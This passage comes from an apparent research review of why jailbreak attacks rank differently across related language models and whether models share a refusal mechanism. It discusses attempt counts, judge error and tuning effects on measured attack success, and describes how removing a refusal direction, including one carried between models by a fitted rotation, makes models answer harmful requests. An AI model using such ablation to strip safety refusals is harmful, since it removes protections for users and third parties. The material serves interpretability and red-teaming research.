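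These shares depend on how the leads are grouped. Chang and colleagues had planned to group pairs of templates by their average lead across all six models of a data recipe. For average leads of 2 to 5 points, this gave reversals in 58.5% of cases for same-recipe models, more than the 50% expected if the two models' orderings were unrelated. But the average includes the two models being compared. A template that leads by 15 points on one model and trails by 9 on another has an average lead of 3 over the two, so the models tend to disagree when the average is small. After seeing the data, the researchers grouped by the lead on one model instead, and the share for leads of 2 to 5 points fell to 43.4%. The table uses this second grouping.

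A difference in the most effective attack may matter little in practice. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on its partner. To keep lucky prompts from inflating the first model's score, they chose the prompts using half of its responses and scored it on the other half. Same-recipe partners were 93.1% as vulnerable to these prompts as the first model, and twins were 99.4% as vulnerable. It was also rare for a prompt to get past one model at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10% of the time. This happened in about 0.2% of cases for same-recipe pairs and only once in 240,825 cases for twins.

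The twins' profiles agree less closely when their safety training differs. When Chang and colleagues gave the same base models different public safety data, the profiles before and after the change correlated at just 0.558. The correlation was 0.821 on HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks but 0.390 on WildJailbreak prompts, perhaps because the original safety data included WildJailbreak's training prompts. Two researchers could therefore disagree about how similar the same two models' weaknesses are because they chose different jailbreaks.

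### Unequal attempts and unequal tuning

A large, precisely measured swap in which attack works best may come from how the researcher ran the attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison by Huang and others on Llama 2 13B. An attack that varies the settings for generating answers had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an optimised suffix. The first figure comes from picking the best of 392 answers to each request, and the second from a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

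Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B a set of 160 requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers highly random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study with about as many tries, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Much of an attack's apparent strength can therefore come from the number of tries.

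The number of tries can also change which attack is best. Suppose X always works on 20% of requests and never on the rest, while Y has a 10% chance of working on each try for any request. With one try per request, X succeeds on 20% of requests and Y on 10%. With ten tries, X stays at 20% and Y rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a researcher allows one try on the small model and ten on the large one, the models will have different best attacks even if they behave identically.

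Unequal tuning raises a similar problem. Someone who optimises a suffix on the small model and reuses it on the large one is testing a direct attack on the small model but only transfer to the large one. Fang and colleagues matched each attack's settings to its original paper, in most cases for GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The 74.5% average on GPT-4o may therefore be partly due to tuning, and some attacks might do better on other models with equal tuning effort.

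An attack's measured success rate also depends on how it is coded. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks using only the papers, then again using the original code as well. The average success rate rose from 66.5% to 86.3%, and the rate for one multi-turn attack rose by 48.6 percentage points. If two teams each write their own version of an attack and test it on one model, they could easily report a swap caused by differences in their code.

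### Judge error

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of true successes that the judge marks as successes, and f the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate is then, on average,

tα + f(1 − α)

Suppose a judge counts a fraction t of successful attack attempts as successes, and also a fraction f of failed ones. If t and f are the same for two attacks on one model, the measured lead of one attack over the other is the true lead multiplied by t − f. The judge's errors then shrink the lead but don't reverse it, as long as t is greater than f. In the hand-labelled audit of the 150 models by Chang and colleagues, t was about 0.98, and the published shares imply an f of about 0.37. At those rates, a true lead of 10 points would appear as about 6, and chance could more easily hide or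 reverse it.

Error rates that differ between models or attacks distort comparisons more. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures would result if the judge's true positive rate t and false positive rate f were 0.76 and 0.16 on the first model and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Checking only the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference.

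Something similar happened among four models that had human labels. The judge scored two of them at 49.3%, but the human labels put them at 26.7% and 33.9%. Chang and colleagues corrected the 150 models' average vulnerability from 52.8% to 27.8% by multiplying the judge's rates by its precision, the share of its non-refusal labels that people confirmed. Precision was 0.553 on WildJailbreak and 0.484 on HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks. If precision really differs this much between kinds of jailbreak, two attacks that the judge scores at 50% have true rates of about 28% and 24%. The audit was too small to confirm this difference, since the intervals for the two precision figures overlap.

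Small models and suffix attacks are both likely to cause failed attacks to be scored as successes. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025) reports that small models sometimes produced text unrelated to the prompt, which inflated success rates under rule-based scoring, so the researchers switched to a safety classifier. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that gibberish suffixes may also produce more rambling answers that judges mistake for successes. A suffix that seems to work best on a family's small model may therefore owe part of its lead to scoring errors.

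A judge that only separates refusals from other answers also misses differences in how much help a model gives. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested models on legitimate biology research prompts and found that nine of 18 frontier models often hedged but still gave some help with the riskiest prompts. If one attack mostly produces such partial answers and another produces full ones, which attack ranks higher can depend on how much help the judge counts as a success.

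### Prompt format, floors and ceilings

Post-training teaches a model to refuse within one chat template, which is an arrangement of marker tokens, so testing the model with another model's template gives it unfamiliar input. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* therefore tested each model with its own template. It used no system prompts.

Testing without a system prompt treats the models alike but may not show how they behave in use. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on five models, using 36 of their biology prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 points on the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points on the other three. The prompts were not jailbreaks, so the figures don't directly apply to attacks, but changes as large as those on the other three models could easily alter which attack is most effective.

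Ties at 0% or 100% can hide the order of attacks. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, several attacks reached 100% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the model had no single most effective attack. On GPT-OSS-120B, 15 attacks tied at zero. If attacks X and Y both reach 100% on a family's small model and Y leads on the large one, we can't tell whether the order changed.

Smaller models are more likely to be near the ceiling. After the same safety training, the 150-million-parameter models that Chang and colleagues tested had an average vulnerability of 78.4%, compared with 49.1% for the one-billion-parameter models. The smaller models never refused 15.4% of the prompts and always refused none, while the larger ones never refused 8.5% and always refused 11.6%.

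Harmless requests in a supposedly harmful set make the most effective attack harder to identify. A model that answers them without any jailbreak adds successes to every attack's total, which pushes the attacks' success rates closer together. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts on political activities from a published jailbreak study against OpenAI's usage policy. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for only one of them, and two were clearly acceptable.

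## What it means for two models to have the same mechanism

Two models can share a mechanism in a weak or a strong sense, and researchers' wording often suggests a strong sense when their evidence supports only a weak one. The table lists these senses roughly from weak to strong.

| Sense of "same" | What would show it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Same function | Both models refuse harmful requests | How either model does so |
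| Same form | Each model has some direction whose removal stops its refusals | Whether the two directions have anything to do with each other |
| Same representation | A rotation carries one model's direction to one that controls refusal in the other | Which components write to the direction, and which prompts activate it |
| Same components | Corresponding attention heads or MLP blocks do the same jobs in both models | Whether they respond equally strongly to each prompt |
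| Same coordinates | One model's direction, used unchanged, controls refusal in the other | Which components write to it, and which prompts activate it |

The order isn't strict. Two models built on one base could use the same direction in the same coordinates while different MLP blocks write to it.

Having the same function is a weak test of having the same mechanism, since a filter that looks for forbidden words also refuses harmful requests. Whether two models have the same function also depends on how finely one describes their behaviour. All 150 models that Chang and colleagues trained refuse some harmful requests, but their vulnerability profiles differ enough to identify each model's pretraining run, usually from as few as 50 prompts.

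The talk of rotations is there because the individual numbers in an activation have no fixed meaning across models. Let Q be a rotation, a matrix that turns vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Replace every activation h in a model by Qh, and adjust the weights that read from and write to the residual stream to match. In a simplified transformer, whose normalisation steps treat all directions alike, the outputs stay exactly the same. The refusal direction becomes Qr̂, and every prompt keeps its projection:

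(Qr̂)·(Qh) = r̂·h

The old and new directions can still look unrelated. If r̂ is (0.6, 0.8), a quarter turn makes it (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to the original. The usual measure of similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 at a right angle, so here it is 0 even though the two models behave identically. A low cosine between the refusal directions of two separately pretrained models is therefore no evidence that their mechanisms differ.

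When two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, the rotation has to be replaced by a map that places the smaller space inside the larger one and preserves lengths and angles.

Researchers also have to match components before comparing them. Swapping two similar attention heads within a layer, along with all their weights, leaves a model's outputs unchanged, so the fifth head in one model has no particular relation to the fifth head in a separately pretrained one. Two components therefore correspond only if they do the same job, which researchers can test by activation patching.

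### Why success in both models shows only the same form

Arditi and colleagues' method finds a direction in one model at a time. If it succeeds in two models, each has such a direction, but the two directions may be unrelated.

Suppose one model refuses when it detects dangerous words and another when it detects a harmful purpose. Most plainly worded harmful requests contain both cues, and most harmless requests contain neither. In each model, the difference-of-means direction will pick up the cue that the model uses, and removing that direction will stop refusals. But only the first model would refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, and only the second would refuse a harmful request in innocent wording. The method can't distinguish the two models because it uses prompts that usually contain both cues or neither.

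### Two ways to add on a clock face

Small networks that learn arithmetic are a good test of these distinctions because researchers can write down candidate algorithms in full. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two numbers modulo 59, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. The two networks they examined most closely had both learned to place the numbers around circles. On each circle, the number a sits at (cos wa, sin wa), where w is 2π/59 times a whole number.

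One algorithm, the Clock, adds the two angles. The other, the Pizza, takes the midpoint between the two points, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor depends on the sum a + b, which is what the network needs. The first depends on the difference a − b and sets how far the midpoint is from the centre. The algorithms then give each candidate answer c a score:

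Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are normally highest at the right answer. But when a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle, the Pizza's extra factor is zero and all answers tie. On an ordinary clock face, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but when a pair is nearly opposite, the factor is close to zero and the answers nearly tie.

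Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network without trainable attention. After they reduced it to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for certain values of a − b. With three circles, accuracy recovered to 91.4%, since pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy didn't depend on a − b.

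On this account, the two networks compute the same function and represent the numbers in very similar ways, but they process those representations differently and so have different weak inputs. Two language models could likewise represent harmfulness in the same way and fail on different prompts.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that the networks differ. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they analysed the trained models published by Zhong and colleagues, taking all the neurons tied to one circle together. In both the supposed Clock and the Pizza, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in those neurons' inputs, and the points formed the disc expected of the Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and the paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

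An earlier paper by many of the same researchers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), reconciles the Clock and the Pizza differently. It treats them as two versions of one abstract algorithm, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the network combines the groups. The paper compares them to a standard search algorithm that one programmer implements with a linked list and another with a queue.

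The disagreement is partly factual, since Zhong and colleagues found a dependence on a − b in only one of their two networks, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found it in both kinds of network. The rest is about the level of description. If both circuits do occur, we can treat them as the same algorithm when explaining why networks learn modular addition at all, but not when predicting which sums a network will get wrong.

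### One network with many explanations

Comparing networks by their components assumes that each network has only one correct account of its parts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

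They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right output with everything else removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found about 536 on average. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

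These results imply that a comparison of two models can find false differences or false matches. Two researchers could study copies of the same XOR network, find different perfect circuits, and report that the copies work differently. Someone hoping to match two different networks could choose from thousands of accounts of each. A claim about matching components is more convincing if the researcher fixed the search procedure in advance and ran it twice on one model to see how often its results differ.

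It is uncertain how severe the problem is in a language model. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. But the number fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, and a language model has to learn many things at once.

### Eleven directions that steer alike

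Refusal directions have a similar problem, because one model can contain several that work. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The categories included hate speech and help with crime, but also requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles.

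Adding any of these directions had much the same effect. At the strength reported for Gemma, the model refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones, whichever direction Joad and colleagues used. These rates are limited evidence of a shared effect, because differences between directions would be hard to detect when the model refuses nearly everything. But they also tried lower strengths and found a similar trade-off between the two refusal rates for most directions. The wording of the refusals varied, with some directions producing moral objections and others producing reminders that the model isn't human.

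Removing the directions showed much clearer differences between them. On a pool of prompts from all the categories, removing one category's direction from Gemma turned between 0% and 14.1% of refusals into answers. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 81.1% of refusals into answers. The mixed direction also had the largest effect in Llama (69.5%) and Qwen (87.1%).

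A toy model shows how directions can be interchangeable for adding and not for removing. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part c and a part of its own:

r₁ = c + s₁, r₂ = c + s₂, and so on

If all these parts have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, any two directions have a cosine of 0.5, which is within the range seen in Gemma. Adding any of the directions adds the same amount of c, so if only c determines whether the model refuses, they all have the same effect on refusal.

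Now take a prompt from category 2, whose activation is c + s₂, and remove the direction of category 1. Applying the ablation formula leaves

½c + s₂ − ½s₁

Half of the shared part, c, remains, which may be enough for a refusal. Removing the average of all 11 directions instead leaves none of c. A single shared control with many category-specific additions would therefore produce both main results.

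Joad and colleagues reach a similar view using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They found a small core of features that recur across the refusal categories and a long tail that belong to only one or a few. The size of the core is harder to judge. They also report that removing a safety direction made refusals collapse on the safety categories, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% result for one such direction on the mixed pool in Gemma.

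Wollschläger and others (2025) found that several independent directions mediate refusal and together form "concept cones". A cone is the set of all vectors made by adding non-negative multiples of given vectors. If the directions are independent, a single shared part can't explain them all. Refusal could still depend on a handful of dimensions out of thousands, but two models might share some of these dimensions and not others. Comparing one direction from each model would miss this partial overlap.

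### Recognising harm and refusing

A model might also recognise that a request is harmful in one step and decide to refuse in another. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for both steps in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They separated the features that mattered for refusal in all seven categories of harm from those that mattered only in some. Suppressing the common features led to many more harmful answers than suppressing the specific ones, even within the category the specific features came from.

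The researchers then suppressed features that represent harm and measured the effect on refusal features later in the network. The refusal features' suppression rate was 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 when random features were suppressed instead. Suppressing the harm features also lowered the probability that the answer would open with "I", as these models' refusals usually do, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. So harm features seem to drive refusal features in both models. A claim about corresponding roles requires this kind of evidence, but here it covers broad groups of features rather than individual components.

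This distinction matters when interpreting studies that only observe activations. In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) conclude that refusal is nonlinear and works differently in different families, because nonlinear methods of plotting activations in two dimensions separated harmful from harmless instructions better than a linear method did. In the linear plots, the separation was clearest at layers 1 and 4 in two Qwen2 models and at much later layers in two Llama 3.2 models. But the study only compared activations on two kinds of instruction and made no interventions. The families may represent harmful text, or just the two datasets, differently and still turn a representation of harm into refusal in the same way.

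Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts: one that the model can't answer because it lacks the knowledge, one that it shouldn't answer for safety reasons, and an answerable version of each. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. The paper also reports that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them. This adds little because it follows from the cosine similarity. Even two directions at right angles would score 0.71.

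The overlap was uneven, because classifiers transferred better in one direction than the other. One trained to separate safety refusals from their answerable versions classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but one trained on the knowledge prompts reached only 58% to 63% on the safety prompts. Features specific to each reason for refusing appeared mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues suggest that the model computes the decision to refuse before the reason for it.

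Many different inputs may activate a single low-dimensional control over refusal. Two models could share this control but differ in which inputs activate it. Finding the same control in both models therefore doesn't show that they recognise harm in the same way, so a claim that they share a "mechanism" should specify whether it means only the control or also how inputs activate it.

### Stopping a refusal is easier than restoring one

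If refusal worked like a switch, turning it on would be about as easy as turning it off. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, using questions with two possible answers, A and B. They ran the model once with instructions to answer and once with instructions to withhold the answer and refuse, then copied activations from one run into the other.

In Qwen2.5 7B, copying the activation at the last position from the answering run into the refusing run made the model give the right answer every time at the best layers, although half of those outputs also contained refusal wording. The reverse copy produced no refusals, and the model still answered half the time. When Liu and colleagues copied the last three positions in this reverse direction, the answers disappeared and 84% of the outputs were refusals. The asymmetry didn't appear when the instruction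 was to give the wrong option instead of refusing, so it isn't a general feature of overriding an answer.

This doesn't contradict Arditi and colleagues, who induced refusal by adding a direction at every token position. Liu and colleagues also needed more than one position to restore refusal. A control can be low-dimensional at each position and still have to act at several positions. Stopping a process by disrupting one thing it needs is often easier than starting it, which may require all of those things at once.

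In the same study, the average difference between refusing and answering activations in Qwen2.5 7B accounted for 84% to 89% of the variation between matched runs at the three layers tested. The difference was similarly concentrated in the 14B and 32B models, but adding or removing it had almost no effect on their behaviour. A researcher who looked only at the geometry would have concluded that refusal took the same form in all three sizes, but the interventions contradicted this for the 14B and 32B models. However, the main experiments studied how models obey an instruction to withhold an answer, and refusals of harmful requests may work differently. The asymmetry between stopping and restoring refusal did appear on a smaller set of harmful prompts.

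Refusal may also be redundant across layers. In an informal test on Llama 3.1 8B, removing a single direction, taken from layer 12, at every layer let 97% of harmful requests through. Removing each layer's own difference-of-means direction instead also let 97% through, and doing this at every layer except 12 let 98% through. Layer 12 is evidently a good place to find a direction, but not the only place where refusal happens. But the test doesn't show that each layer has a separate mechanism, because the residual stream carries information forward and the layers' directions may all reflect one signal. If so, removal at layer 13 would take out most of what was left in at layer 12.

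A part that takes over when another fails would be stronger evidence of backup. Joad and colleagues cite Prakash and others (2026) for such features, which stay inactive until someone suppresses earlier refusal features. Two models could have the same main control but different backups, and the difference would show only after someone intervened on that control.

### Which sense the example needs

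Philosophers call it multiple realisation when different underlying structures carry out the same function. Carl Craver, Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, among others, have written about when such structures count as the same mechanism. The answer depends at least partly on what one wants to explain. A petrol car and an electric car have the same function, which is enough to explain why either gets its owner to work. To explain why only the electric car loses a third of its range in winter, one has to describe what drives the wheels. Méloux and colleagues similarly argue that several explanations of a neural network can coexist when they serve different purposes, and that stating the purpose makes clear what an explanation has to achieve.

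In the running example, we want to explain why attack X beats attack Y on the small model but loses to it on the large one. Defining "same mechanism" as the same function is too weak for this. Defining it as the same form is also too weak, because two unrelated directions would satisfy it. Defining it as the same coordinates doesn't work if the two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions. A researcher could use that definition only for models with a common base, such as the twins.

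Requiring a complete match of components would be too strict a definition of "the same mechanism". If corresponding parts also had to respond equally to every prompt, two models that shared a mechanism would fail on the same prompts, and the fact that these two fall to different attacks would be evidence against a shared mechanism.

The two models in the example therefore need to share a representation of refusal. This means that a direction from the small model also controls refusal in the large one, once it is mapped into the large model's activation space. We could then say that both models have the same refusal control. Attack X could still move the small model further along this direction than the large one, and attack Y could do the opposite.

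## How to test whether the mechanism is shared

A researcher can test in six steps whether two models share a representation of refusal.

| Step | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|
| 1. Find a refusal direction in each model | Each model separates harmful from harmless instructions |
| 2. Remove it and, in a separate run, remove a random direction | Refusal in that model depends on this direction in particular |
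| 3. Compare the two directions as they stand | If the cosine is high, the models use similar coordinates for refusal |
| 4. Fit a map between the models' activations on the same prompts | The activations correspond from prompt to prompt |
| 5. Carry one model's direction through the map and remove it in the other | The carried direction controls refusal in the second model |
| 6. Repeat step 5 with a map fitted on mismatched prompts | If refusal now survives, step 5 depended on the right pairing |

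Removing a direction tests only whether doing so stops refusals. Liu and colleagues found that stopping refusals is easier than producing them, so in steps 2 and 5 it is worth also adding the direction to harmless prompts to see whether the model refuses them.

### Each model's own direction

The first two steps apply the method of Arditi and colleagues to each model separately. Both models should get the same prompts, because the direction depends somewhat on them. Joad and colleagues drew 100 small samples of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts and computed a direction from each. These directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with a reference direction from the same data. With a reference from a different mix of datasets, the average fell to 0.84.

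The direction also mixes harm with refusal, because the model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones. When Joad and colleagues compared harmless prompts the model refused with harmless prompts it answered, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual one. So the test covers only refusals of harmful requests, and two models that pass it may still differ in how they refuse for other reasons.

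Step 2 includes a random direction because removing any direction disturbs the model a little, and that alone may stop it from refusing. Chang and colleagues removed refusal directions from twelve models, made from three pretraining runs on one dataset with four post-training seeds each. On plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, the average non-refusal rate was 0.264. Removing each model's own direction raised it to 0.941. Removing a random direction, which they tried in three of the models, changed the rate by at most 0.025. At most 0.5% of the answers were incoherent or impossible to judge.

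The random-direction control rules out general damage but little else. In a large space, a random direction is nearly at right angles to everything the model uses, so this test could easily miss a second direction that also controls refusal.

### Matching two activation spaces

Chang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.947 between the refusal directions of twins, which share a base model, measured at one fixed layer and position. For models from different pretraining runs, the average was −0.021, and every pair was within 0.046 of zero. Two random directions in 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so the directions from different runs look unrelated. But they would also look unrelated if the models had the same representation in rotated coordinates.

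To tell these cases apart, the researcher runs both models on the same prompts and pairs up their activations. Let the columns of a matrix X be the first model's activations and the columns of Y the second model's activations at the same places, each with that model's average subtracted. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation R that brings RX as close as possible to Y, measured by the total squared distance. Peter Schönemann published the solution in 1966:

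YXᵀ = UΣVᵀ, and R = UVᵀ

The first equation is a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and a second rotation (rotations here include reflections). The solution keeps the two rotations and drops the stretch.

Suppose two prompts have activations (1, 0) and (0, 2) in the first model, and (0, 1) and (−2, 0) in the second. If we skip subtracting the averages, YXᵀ has rows (0, −4) and (1, 0). This matrix stretches the two axes by factors of 1 and 4, then applies a quarter turn. R is the quarter turn alone, and it maps each activation in the first model exactly to the second model's activation for the same prompt.

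A more flexible choice is ridge regression, which allows any matrix W but penalises large entries by an amount λ:

W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Unlike R, the map W can stretch some directions more than others, so it can turn a nearly unrelated direction into one close to the second model's refusal direction. Suppose the first model's activations vary equally in two dimensions, while the second model's vary ten times as much along its refusal direction as across it. The best W may then multiply the first coordinate by 10 and leave the second alone. This would turn (0.1, 0.995), a direction that lies almost entirely along the second coordinate, into (1, 0.995), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the second model's refusal direction. Removing the mapped direction could well suppress refusals, even though the match comes almost entirely from W. A rotation preserves angles, so the cosine would stay at 0.1.

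This happens in real models too. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) sent random directions through ridge maps and got cosines of up to 0.515 with the target model's own refusal direction. They conclude that a claim of transfer shouldn't rest on a cosine.

A rotation cannot turn an arbitrary direction into a refusal direction, but it can still have this problem. If the fitting prompts include harmful and harmless ones, a map that takes each of the first model's activations close to the second model's activation for the same prompt also takes the first model's average for each group close to the second model's. It therefore takes the first model's difference of means close to the second's. Some of the success in step 5 may then come only from both models separating the same two groups of prompts.

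The remedy is to keep harmful prompts out of the fit. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, fits a map that carries directions from a small model to its larger sibling, using only benign inputs. The map is a ridge regression between the models' main components, so it can still stretch those directions. A rotation fitted only on benign text would avoid both the harmful prompts and the stretching.

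Step 6 has a similar weakness. If harmful prompts are mismatched with harmless ones, the map will fail even if it had captured only the difference between the two groups. Mismatching prompts only within each group would be a stricter control.

If the two models' activations differ in width, a map from the wider space to the narrower one has to discard some dimensions. In the running example, it is therefore safer to map the small model's direction into the large model's space.

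### Transfer between sizes and between architectures

In the published case closest to the running example, Oozeer and others (2025) used a fitted map to transfer refusal between two model sizes. Bosco and Srinivasan accept that such transfers work, but argue that a flexible map alone can't show that the representations are shared. So they used rotations instead, and tested them on models that differ far more than two sizes of one family do.

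Bosco and Srinivasan used two transformers, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, as sources. The main target, Falcon-Mamba 7B, is a state-space model, which has no attention and carries information through the text in a running state. The other targets were RWKV-6, a recurrent model, and Zamba2 7B, which combines attention with state-space layers. They read the directions from the output of a layer's main component, before the model adds it to the residual stream. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that received an unsafe answer, according to a judge model.

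| Target and place of removal | Source | Nothing removed | Carried direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space output | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The Falcon-Mamba result is clear. Removing the carried directions works as well as removing the model's own, which gives 41.5%, and removing a random direction has no effect. The RWKV-6 result is weaker because removing a random direction already produces unsafe answers to a third of the prompts. The effect at Zamba2's attention output is small, and the paper calls it indecisive.

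Bosco and Srinivasan trained a probe, a linear classifier that detects harmful prompts from activations, on Llama and rotated it into Falcon-Mamba. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The probe scored 1.00 in Falcon-Mamba, but in the mismatched-prompt control, where they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, it scored 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

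They also fitted the probes and the rotation with one category of prompts left out each time. The carried probe did well and badly on the same categories as Falcon-Mamba's own probe, with a correlation of 0.99. They argue that this rules out a map that had merely found the target's own harm direction. But a probe along that direction would fail on the same categories too, so the correlation can't rule out such a map. The evidence for a shared representation comes from the rotation and the removal tests.

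The result also depends on how one scales the activations before fitting. With raw activations, a few dimensions with large values dominated the fit. The directions carried over from Llama and Mistral had cosines of only 0.68 and 0.35 with Falcon-Mamba's own, and removing them hardly changed its behaviour. The successes in the table came after Bosco and Srinivasan standardised each dimension, which raised both cosines to 0.998. Standardising rescales each dimension separately, so if one converts the direction back to the original units, the full map can stretch as well as rotate.

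In the opposite direction, from Falcon-Mamba into Mistral, removal through a rotation gave an apparent success rate of 92.5%, but only 3.0% of the answers were coherent. Bosco and Srinivasan don't count this result as evidence, so their rotation evidence covers only transfer into models that aren't pure transformers.

Their ridge maps worked both ways in three pairs of models, and removing the carried-over refusal direction always produced more unsafe answers than removing a random one. This comparison is weaker than it looks because, after mapping each random direction, they removed its component along the target's refusal direction. That fairly tests whether removing an unrelated direction is harmless, but it hides any tendency of the map to turn random directions into refusal directions.

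Adding Llama's mapped direction in Falcon-Mamba lowered a jailbreak's success rate from 97.0% to 28.5%, so this direction could strengthen refusal as well as remove it.

If a refusal direction can transfer between models from different developers with different architectures, successful transfer within one family may be weak evidence of anything specific to that family. It could reflect something that most chat models have in common.

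### Transfer between pretraining runs

Chang and colleagues applied the rotation test to their twelve models. Each model in turn was the target, and its donor was the model built from a different base model with the same post-training seed. They fitted the rotation on 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions that they hadn't used to find the directions, pairing the activations at every token except the first.

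Their measure is the relative rise. Let v₀ be the target's non-refusal rate on plain harmful requests with nothing removed, v_own the rate after removing its own direction, and v_carried the rate after removing the carried one. The relative rise is

T = (v_carried − v₀) / (v_own − v₀)

A value of 0 means removing the carried direction had no effect, and a value of 1 means it worked as well as removing the target's own direction.

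The model on the first base with the first post-training seed has a non-refusal rate of 0.234. Removing its own direction raises the rate to 0.954, a rise of 0.720. The rotated donor direction has a relative rise of 0.787, so removing it raises the rate by 0.787 × 0.720, or about 0.567, to roughly 0.80. Without the rotation, the same donor direction has a relative rise of 0.025, which raises the rate by less than 0.02. With the mismatched map, the relative rise is −0.004.

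Across all twelve targets, the relative rises were as follows.

| Direction removed from the target | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A twin's, unrotated | 1.007 | 0.810 | 1.264 |
| Donor's, unrotated | 0.003 | −0.018 | 0.025 |
| Donor's, rotated | 0.903 | 0.427 | 1.200 |
| Donor's, through the mismatched map | 0.043 | −0.117 | 0.289 |

Values can exceed 1 because a model's own direction isn't always the most effective one to remove. The target with a relative rise of 1.200 reached only 0.799 with its own direction removed, so removing the donor's direction could have a larger effect.

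Chang and colleagues decided in advance to count a transfer as a success if the relative rise was at least 0.5 and exceeded the mismatched map's by at least 0.3. Eleven of the twelve targets passed. The carried directions also worked on jailbreak prompts, where they raised the average non-refusal rate from 0.489 to 0.938. The rate was 0.963 with the targets' own directions and 0.538 with the mismatched map.

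The twelve targets involve only three pairings of base models, so they are not twelve independent tests. The results might be noticeably better or worse with a different set of pretraining runs. The experiment also tested only removing the carried directions, so it is unknown whether adding them would induce refusal.

Chang and colleagues give two reasons for caution. The first concerns the chat template's marker tokens, which are the same in every prompt and make up about half of the paired activations. Leaving them out lowers the cosine between the rotated donor direction and the directions of the four targets on the first base model from 0.92–0.96 to 0.12–0.30. The transfer to these four models may therefore depend on how the two networks represent the markers. This is plausible because the refusal directions come from marker positions, but it would be a narrower correspondence than a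 match across the whole activation space.

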